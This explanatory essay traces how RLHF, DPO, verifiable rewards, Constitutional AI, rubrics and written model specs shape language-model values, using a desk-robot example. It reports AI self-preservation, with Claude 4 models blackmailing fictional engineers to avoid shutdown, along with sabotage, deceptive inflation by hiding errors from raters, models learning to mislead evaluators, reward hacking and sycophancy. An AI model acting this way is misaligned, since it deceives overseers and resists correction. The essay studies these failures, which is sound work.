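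Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 in three stages and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. This gives the model a reasonable starting point, so the later comparisons are between plausible answers.

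Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model to these pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

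Third, the model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the PPO algorithm adjusted the model so that its answers would score higher. This stage needed no new human labels. Each episode consisted of one prompt and one answer, so the model didn't have to plan over a long conversation.

### The penalty for drifting

In the third stage, the model could find strange answers that the reward model had never seen and happened to score highly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that the first stage had produced:

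reward for an answer = r(x, y) − κ × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π₀ the starting model and π the model in training. The weight κ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / κ)

Suppose the desk robot starts out keeping half of all handwritten notes, and keeping a note scores 2.2 more than throwing it away. With κ = 1, it ends up keeping 90 percent of them, which matches the share of raters who preferred this. With κ = 10, the stronger penalty holds it close to its starting behavior, and it keeps only 55 percent. With κ = 0.1, it throws away about one note in 3.5 billion. When the penalty is this weak, the robot almost always does what the majority preferred, and the ten raters who wanted the notes thrown away have almost no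 effect.

The formula can only change the probabilities of actions the starting model might already take. If the starting model would never ask the programmer a question, no reward will make the trained robot ask one.

### What InstructGPT achieved

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where answers should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it showed no significant improvement on tests of bias.

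The training made the models worse at some standard language tasks, an effect Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". Mixing in some of the original training on internet text prevented most of this decline.

Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but the experiment remains useful because it estimated quantities that earlier designs had guessed, such as Yudkowsky's rate of mistaken objections. Ouyang and colleagues found that two contractors agreed about the same pair of answers 73 percent of the time. If every pair were equally hard, this would mean that each contractor departs from the majority view about 16 percent of the time. At that error rate, one "No" would raise the desk robot's probability for W from 10 percent to about 36 percent, not to the 99.90 percent that Yudkowsky's figure gave.

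They also tested how well a reward model generalises to new people by splitting the contractors into five groups, training on four, and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of contractors in the held-out group 69.6 percent of the time. That isn't far below what is possible, because people disagree so often that even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match individual choices only between 73 and 84 percent of the time.

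All these figures measure agreement with contractors. Ouyang and colleagues said they had trained the model on the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and not on human values in general. The contractors also had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted. They put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so training and evaluation had somewhat different targets.

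### Features that nobody had to list

The early inverse reinforcement learning methods relied on features that a person had listed, as did earlier work by Akrour and colleagues on learning from comparisons. The 2017 networks learned their own features from the pixels of Atari games.

Language models went further because they start with features learned from text. Before a reward model built on one is trained on any comparisons, it has probably been trained on thousands of passages about signatures, contracts and letters from friends, which makes some ways of treating the signed letter much more likely than others. InstructGPT gives some evidence of this kind of generalisation. More than 96 percent of its training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, but it sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about programs.

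The most important thing RLHF added was a pretrained network. In the earlier designs, somebody had to supply hypotheses such as W. The network supplies something that does the same job without anyone writing it down, but nobody can easily tell what it has supplied. A programmer could ask Yudkowsky's imagined AI which rule it had inferred about notes, whereas a reward model only returns a score.

### Training without a separate reward model

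Reinforcement learning on a reward model is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip it. They started from the formula for the best policy under the drift penalty, which turns a reward into a policy, and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = κ × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is very hard to compute, but it cancels in a comparison because both answers have the same prompt. Developers can therefore replace the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with the language model's own probabilities and train the model directly to predict which answer people preferred. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the model had ranked the two wrongly. In the desk example with κ = 1 and an even start,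 the formula fits the raters' answers when the robot keeps 90 percent of the notes, the same result reinforcement learning would have reached.

Because the term cancels, any method based on such comparisons can learn only the differences in reward between answers, not whether any of the answers was good. If raters see only two ways of throwing a note away, they can say which is neater, but the robot won't learn that it should have kept the note.

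Direct preference optimisation (DPO) did well in the first tests. GPT-4 rated its summaries above human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. The evidence from dialogue is weaker, because Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than its base model, so they used another method as a stand-in for PPO. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters.

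In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. This is convenient, but it means training without the fresh feedback that stopped the Pong agents from playing endless volleys. Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation would appear in DPO.

### The place of RLHF in 2026

Human comparisons no longer supply most of the reward in some of the best-documented training recipes. If a program can check an answer, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution, it can supply the reward directly. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make a task checkable if they can. A checking program is fast, nearly free and consistent, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit.

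NVIDIA has described its training recipes in unusual detail. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) went through fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning in many environments at once, and then RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) kept a similar order. Its report describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the primary stage and RLHF as a way to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) instead used a single large RLVR stage, followed by training on signals from more than ten specialised teacher models. Learned preferences also affect the earlier fine-tuning stage, where a reward model selects the best of several candidate chat answers for the training data.

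A statistical survey from April 2026, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the checkable rewards used in RLVR are less noisy but may be very rare. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and, like Nemotron 3 Ultra, makes 16 attempts per training step, about 98 percent of the steps contain no correct answer to learn from. The survey concludes that RLHF and RLVR complement each other, because people still have to judge tasks that are subjective or depend on context. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that RLVR works for mathematics and code but doesn't extend to tasks that are hard to verify. For the desk robot, a program could check that every printout is in the recycling tray, but not whether a note mattered to somebody.

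The human part of RLHF has also become more indirect. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model is a large language model that can reason before it judges. It compares every pair of answers to a prompt, so 16 answers would need 120 comparisons, far more than people could supply during training. Its training data included human preferences and synthetic safety examples. NVIDIA ran the RLHF stage only with the policy's reasoning on. Including answers without reasoning slightly improved some scores but damaged instruction following so much that the model couldn't fully regain what it had learned from verifiable rewards.

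*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, collected no new human labels. It took prompts from a public set of human comparisons, ignored the labels when training the policy, and scored the answers with an existing open reward model. Its report still calls this stage RLHF, although any human judgements came only through the data used to build the reward model. DPO has also moved away from human comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) used it to train on images, but sorted the answers into good and bad by whether they were correct.

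The companies with the most widely used models say less about their methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, states that the company employs crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, and that its post-training aims at the values in a written constitution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists both human-preference data and reinforcement learning data. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentions data from users and human trainers, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason. These documents show that the companies still use human judgements, but not how much of the models' final behaviour comes from them.

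### Reward models that know when they are guessing

An ordinary reward model scores the signed letter the same way it scores the thousandth handwritten note. If it predicts a 50 percent split, people may be divided about letters, or the model may never have seen one. *RewardUQ* (2026) distinguishes methods that measure only how close two scores are from methods that estimate uncertainty about the reward itself. More comparisons would remove uncertainty about the reward but not a real division of opinion.

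Ensembles like the one from 2017 are still the most common way to estimate uncertainty in a reward model. The main alternative is a Bayesian reward model, which keeps a probability distribution over many settings of the network's weights instead of a single best setting, as the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains. This brings reward models closer to Dewey's pool of utility functions, though the distribution covers only the functions that one kind of network can express.

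Developers mostly use the reward model's uncertainty to make training more pessimistic, by lowering the reward where the model's estimates are uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a distribution over rewards, from which developers can derive a single adjusted reward for ordinary training. The policy then gains less from producing outputs whose reward is uncertain.

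Pessimism can lead the robot to act incautiously. Suppose the three predictors in the table all score throwing the letter away at 0, but score keeping it at +2.2, 0 and −2.2. Keeping it averages 0, but subtracting the spread lowers that to about −1.8, so the robot throws the letter away. If the predictors had instead agreed about keeping the letter and disagreed about throwing it away, the robot would have kept it under the same rule. Comparisons between the two outcomes can't distinguish these cases because they only determine the difference between the two scores, so a designer has to decide which outcome counts as the safe baseline.

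Another approach does not change the rewards but gives unreliable ones less influence. A popular training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, so training pushes the policy towards the fourth answer and away from the others. This is a mistake if the 5 was only a guess. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates how reliable each score is and reweights the comparison within the group accordingly. In experiments on three preference datasets, this reduced reward hacking and improved answer quality compared with standard GRPO. The estimates come from conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set the margins of error. The usual guarantee for these margins assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones, which becomes less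 true as the policy changes.

In these methods, the uncertainty affects training, but the finished policy doesn't necessarily act on it. Dewey's agent might well ask about the signed letter, whereas a robot trained by RLHF will ask only if its reward model scores asking highly enough. A rater who sees two short clips may well prefer the one in which the robot does the job without asking.

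## Written principles as a source of values

Comparisons of notes and printouts gave the desk robot no guidance about a typed letter signed in ink. The programmer could instead tell it, "Keep anything handwritten, because it cannot be replaced." This sentence contains a rule and a reason. The rule covers diaries, sticky notes and birthday cards, even if nobody has compared ways of treating them. The rule doesn't clearly cover the letter, but the reason does, because a new printout would lack the signature.

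The reason can also count against the rule. A handwritten reminder to buy milk is handwritten, but anybody could write it again.

A value learner could apply the reason using ordinary probabilities. Suppose the robot is 80 percent sure that the programmer cares about irreplaceable things and 70 percent sure that the letter is irreplaceable. If the two are independent, there is at least a 56 percent chance that throwing the letter away is wrong, far above the robot's threshold of 17 percent. For a circular with a printed signature, which has perhaps a 2 percent chance of being irreplaceable, the same reason contributes only a 1.6 percent chance that throwing it away is wrong.

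Yudkowsky expected programmers to explain themselves to an AI in this way. Developers now use written principles and reasons to train language models, although in some methods the model being trained never sees the text.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how they trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless with 16 written principles and no human labels for harm. Their method had two stages, revision and comparison:

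1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer.
2. The model criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. It does this four times, with a new random choice each time.
3. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model sees both, along with one randomly chosen principle, and judges which answer fits it better.
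5. These judgements, mixed with human comparisons about helpfulness, train a reward model. The rest is ordinary RLHF.

The researchers used about 183,000 AI judgements of harmlessness and 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness.

Each AI judgement is a probability. Suppose the judging model, given the programmer's sentence, assigns a probability of 80 percent to "keep the signed letter". A reward model that fits this label scores keeping the letter ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than throwing it away. The earlier comparisons fit score differences of +2.2, 0 and −2.2 equally well.

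When the judging model reasoned step by step before judging, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100 percent. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent. A judgement of 99 percent then becomes 60 percent, and the difference in reward shrinks from 4.6 to 0.4. The restricted probability is a training setting and no longer measures the model's confidence.

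Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for harm. Written principles were also easy to correct. Some over-trained models lectured users or added stock reassurances, so the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labels, they would probably have had to collect new comparisons.

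The principle for each judgement is chosen at random, so each of the 16 is used for about a sixteenth of the judgements. Bai and colleagues found that using all 16 made the reward model more robust than using one, but the procedure does not give a principle less weight if it turns out to be wrong.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric splits a judgement into separate criteria, often written for a single prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual reward as a weighted sum:

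reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w_K × s_K

Here s₁ is the score on the first criterion, w₁ is its weight, and K is the number of criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

A rubric for the desk might give 5 points for keeping everything handwritten, 2 for keeping typed sheets that can't be replaced, 2 for recycling the other printouts, and 1 for a neat stack. A robot that throws away the signed letter but does everything else right scores 8 out of 10. So does a robot that keeps the letter but leaves the printouts on the desk. The programmer might be furious about the letter and hardly notice the printouts, but both robots get the same reward.

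Some criteria are also easier to learn than others. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 prompts and about seven expert-checked criteria per prompt. After training, 30 of 81 validation answers met every criterion, up from 21. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. If this pattern held for the desk, the robot would learn to stack sheets neatly before it learned which sheets belonged in the stack.

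*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to treating the results as evidence. It borrows a model from educational testing, in which passing a hard question is different evidence from passing an easy one, and uses the pattern of passed and failed criteria to infer an answer's hidden quality. On four sets of tasks, this raised the average criterion score by 1.7 points over a standard method. The method accounts for uncertainty about how good an answer is by the rubric's standard, but still takes that standard as given.

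### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI, the principles determine the labels, but the final model never has to learn the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the text of a policy and how to reason from it.

The developers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They put the relevant part of the policy in its instructions and have it reason about the policy while answering prompts. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results. The developers then delete the policy from the instructions and train the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so it has to learn to recall the policy without being shown it. They then train it with reinforcement learning, using scores from the same reward model.

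In one example, a user uses a simple cipher to ask how to make payments the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, recalls the policy on helping with crimes, and refuses. A desk robot trained the same way might reason that the letter is typed, that the programmer wanted to keep what can't be replaced, and that a signature can't be reprinted.

OpenAI found that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. This is evidence that the method as a whole works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the policy text, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, could reason before it answered.

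### Two published documents

The most prominent texts of this kind are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, with which all other guidance and training should be consistent. It is written mainly for Claude. When Anthropic published it in January 2026, it was over 35,000 tokens long (Willison 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Before then, someone had got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite much of it from memory, and Anthropic confirmed that the text was part of the model's training. Anthropic argues for including reasons because a model has to understand why people want something before it can apply broad principles to new situations (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*).

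The Model Spec is mainly for human readers, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Spec sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Users and developers can override its defaults but not its hard rules. It also contains short examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, usually for difficult cases.

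OpenAI wants to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everybody. This is almost the reverse of the 2001 design, in which benefiting people is the AI's only supergoal.

Neither company claims that its models fully match its document. On tests covering the Model Spec, OpenAI measured compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI says such gaps can arise when a model produces the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behaves differently in new situations.

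### Do reasons generalise better than examples?

The best evidence that they do comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 out of this, and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime in test scenarios:

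| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these reasoned scenarios | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

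Training on examples of good behaviour alone removed about a third of the misaligned choices, and training on examples that also gave reasons removed more than four fifths. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. A model trained on this data still behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself, and it also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the reasoned answers may also have contained better values. To produce them, the researchers told the model to be transparent, follow established rules and let humans make final decisions. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer as a final step to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and leaving out this step raised the misalignment rate to 19 percent. Answers produced without it probably still gave reasons, since such advice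 is hard to give without them, so the quality of the answers must have mattered a great deal.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before any chat training. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

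Other researchers have found that the effects of such documents are fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who minimise cost. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. The documents determined which motive the models followed when the examples fit both, just as the programmer's reason determines what to do with the letter.

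The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The charter group now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

All 164 examples that could distinguish the two motives favoured profit. The other 8,028 fit both equally well, so they are no evidence for either. A Bayesian learner might therefore have made the same change. But it would first have weighed the chance that the examples were mistaken against the chance that the documents were, and Yudkowsky's AI could have asked its programmers which were wrong. Ordinary training does not explicitly weigh these chances or ask.

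Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the documents covered but the later examples didn't. When all the examples followed the charter, models learned the demonstrated rules well without the documents. For two rules missing from the examples, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. The gains shrank when the researchers also removed worked cases of those two rules from the documents, so descriptions alone had some effect, but not enough to rely on.

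OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported similarly disappointing results. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and why. The effect was clear on questions close to those documents but mostly vanished in realistic conversations and tasks. On several tests, documents about AIs that choose badly produced better behaviour. The experiment left out the safety training that would normally follow, and its documents were fictional scenarios, mostly about other AIs, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results.

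Like reasons in documents, rewarded behaviour can generalise. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded good behaviour in realistic scenarios and saw improvements outside the areas they had trained on. The improvements held up when people tried to push the model into behaving badly.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) measured how much information models recovered about 236 criteria from written messages. In one version of the test, models recovered an average of 0.046 bits from the written definition alone and 0.048 bits when examples were added. But 131 of the criteria received no examples in that version, so the average would understate any benefit from adding them.

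Together, these experiments favour using both reasons and examples, as Kutasov and colleagues also recommend. The disagreement is mostly about how well a text can guide a model in cases that no example covers, which are the cases where the programmer would most want to rely on the reason she gave.

### How close this comes to programmer affirmations

Current training resembles the 2001 design in using ordinary statements, with reasons, to guide a learner in new cases. In deliberative alignment, the model even seems to absorb the policy as Yudkowsky's AI would absorb an affirmation, since it still applies the policy after the text is deleted. But Yudkowsky's AI would absorb a claim by confirming it independently, whereas a language model can learn to recall a false claim just as well as a true one.

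In early Friendly AI, a programmer's affirmation was also evidence, and the AI was supposed to estimate how likely it was to be wrong. Most current methods use the text to shape the training data or the reward, without estimating how likely the principle is to be right or how reliable its author is. The probabilities in Constitutional AI measure how likely one answer is to fit a principle better than another. If the programmer has scanned all her notes, her statement that "it cannot be replaced" is false, but a judge that gives a 99 percent probability that the robot followed her sentence will still reward the robot for keeping the notes.

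Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior distribution over possible criteria, which sounds closer to Dewey's value learner. But they say that methods such as Constitutional AI put all of the probability on one fixed set of principles, and Bayes' rule can never lower a probability of 1. Methods that write a rubric for each prompt usually produce a single rubric with no measure of uncertainty. Some newer systems revise their rubrics during training, but Shan and Shao caution that few of these revisions are real Bayesian updates.

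People make most of the corrections to written principles. OpenAI revises the Model Spec in response to public criticism, internal testing and new products, then trains models on the new version. This is a sensible way to fix a bad principle, but it depends on a person noticing the problem. The 2001 design was meant to let the AI notice such problems too.

One can object that a language model doesn't need an explicit probability for each principle. It was trained on millions of instructions, along with the excuses, exceptions and arguments that followed them. It may have learned from these that "anything handwritten" probably doesn't include a reminder to buy milk, and that people who give a reason are sometimes wrong about it.

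Some evidence supports this view. Bai and colleagues found that their judging model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated when it didn't reason first, so answers it gave an 80 percent chance of being right were right about 80 percent of the time. In Anthropic's experiments, models that remembered the constitution better also tended to answer open questions about their values better and to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than the wording. The advice data shows that what a model learns from explaining a principle can affect what it does.

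But a model can understand a principle without being governed by it. The charter group still endorsed the charter after it had mostly stopped following it. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap between what a model said Claude believes and what it said it believes itself.

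None of this evidence concerns the author's reliability. Researchers could test whether models implicitly track it by training two models on the same principles and reasons, and giving one of them convincing evidence that the author's earlier reasons had often been wrong. If they do, that model should rely less on the new reasons and ask more questions about them.

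## Mistaken, manipulable and over-optimised feedback

Raters' reliability matters because they miss problems, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to make them miss more.

### Raters who cannot see the bin

Suppose the 100 raters who compared clips of the desk robot now see only the desk after the robot has finished. One clip shows a note on the desk, and the other shows a bare desk because the note is in the bin. If 90 of them prefer the bare desk, the fitted difference between keeping the note and binning it changes from +2.2 to −2.2, and adding more raters wouldn't correct the error.

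Similarly, in early work on learning from human comparisons, a simulated robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions this example briefly.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns in such cases. They assumed that a rater forms a belief about what happened from what she sees, then chooses by the usual exponential formula, applied to the average reward under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her choice as a judgement of what really happened, so even with unlimited comparisons it rewards whatever looks good to her.

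Suppose the robot can also file the note in a drawer, which is worth 3 because the desk is clear and the note is safe. Throwing the note away is worth −5 and leaving it on the desk is worth 0. Filing it in front of the camera is worth only 2, because the rater has to watch a longer clip. If she sees a bare desk but didn't see the robot file the note, she has to guess where it went.

| What the robot does | True value | Value to a rater who puts the chance of binning at 10% | Value to a rater who puts it at 50% |
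|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the note on the desk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Files it off camera | 3 | 2.2 | −1 |
| Throws it away off camera | −5 | 2.2 | −1 |
| Files it on camera | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The trusting rater's ratings give the robot no reason to file the note instead of binning it. Binning it earns better ratings than leaving it on the desk only because she overestimates the result. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. With the suspicious rater, the robot earns the best ratings by filing every note on camera, although filing off camera is worth more. They call this overjustification. They proved that any policy that is best under RLHF but not truly best shows at least one of these faults. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

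An obvious remedy is to model what the rater can see, which in principle can recover the truth from the same misleading ratings. If throwing notes away were harmless and worth +1, a bare desk would be worth 2.8 on average to the trusting rater, and about 94 raters in 100 would prefer it, but only 90 did. A learner that knew all the other numbers would therefore raise the probability of W, the hypothesis that throwing notes away is wrong, from 10 to about 31 percent.

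But it would need the value of filing. If filing were worth +2.33 and binning +1, exactly 90 in 100 would again prefer the bare desk. A single clip that showed the bin would distinguish the two cases, which no number of these comparisons could do.

Lang and colleagues tested this remedy on simulated software installations, in which the rater saw only a log and the agent could hide error messages. Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four settings where standard RLHF failed. In the fourth, the feedback was ambiguous and the agent still hid errors. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful settings, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They proved that, where there is no ambiguity, a small error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. Getting such a model at all is harder, since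 real people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state.

Yudkowsky anticipated this failure fairly well in his 2001 design. His AI would look for factual errors behind a programmer's judgement, so it could tell her that the note was in the bin and ask whether she still approved. This would work if somebody built the AI and it wanted to correct her. Dewey's agent takes account of everything it has observed, including the bin, but Dewey leaves its designers to work out what an uninformed approval is evidence for. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had warned in general about wrong models of the teacher, and Lang and colleagues' remedy is a better model.

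### Raters who are persuaded

Raters can also judge wrongly even when they see everything relevant. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether ordinary training makes such mistakes more likely, even when nobody is trying to produce a deceptive model.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it and could use their own test cases. The researchers compared the verdicts on each model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

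| Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Human error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions: ratings of arguments on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second, people did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy.

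When the trained question-answering model was wrong, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. After training, the programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that people wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

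Approval after training is therefore much weaker evidence. Suppose that, both before and after training, half of the answers are correct and people approve 80 percent of the correct ones. With the false positive rates in the second row, an approved answer has a 66 percent chance of being correct before training but only a 55 percent chance afterwards. A learner that measured its teachers' reliability once, before training, and kept using that figure would be overconfident.

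These were small models by current standards, and the programming reward only imitated how people check code. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. This remedy works wherever a program or a patient expert can determine the right answer, but human raters are least needed in those cases.

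Detecting the problem from the model's internal activity was less successful. A probe that reads this activity did little better than chance on the models in this experiment, although it had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

### Agreeing with the user

People also like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants consistently tailored their answers to users' views. In existing comparison data, people were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

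A slight preference of this kind can have a large effect when training is strong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that light training increases agreement with false claims if agreeing answers get a higher reward on average than correcting ones. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false claim 20 percent of the time, and raters prefer agreement 55 to 45, which gives a fitted difference in reward of 0.2. With a drift penalty of κ = 1, training raises the model's rate of agreement to 23 percent, but with a weaker penalty of κ = 0.1 it rises to 65 percent. A model that starts out almost certain of the right answer changes much less.

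Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing, just large enough that training doesn't increase sycophancy. In this example, the penalty is 0.2. This should work where developers can tell that the user's claim is false, but when a user asks whether to leave a job, nobody may be able to say which answers deserve the penalty.

Sycophancy also has sources other than human approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from the raw pretrained model to the released assistant. They measured how strongly each version favoured its answer and how much a claim changed that preference. Even the raw models shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable person.

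That much is close to what Yudkowsky wanted, since a statement from a reliable source is evidence. But the assistants also learned to back down when a user objected to their answer, which raw models mostly didn't do. When the objection named another answer, most assistants gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

Whether a model should change its answer when a user objects depends partly on how confident it was. Suppose a user is nine times as likely to object when the answer is wrong as when it is right. An objection should then lower a confidence of 99 percent to 92 percent, so the model should keep its answer, but it should lower a confidence of 60 percent to 14 percent, so the model should change its mind. An assistant that backs down equally often in both cases is complying with the user rather than learning from her.

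There is some dispute about what these studies measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways of defining sycophancy for a test and objected that researchers hadn't asked whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic. This is a fair criticism of studies of flattery and tone, but it matters less when a model abandons a correct answer to a factual question.

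OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released in April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assessment didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

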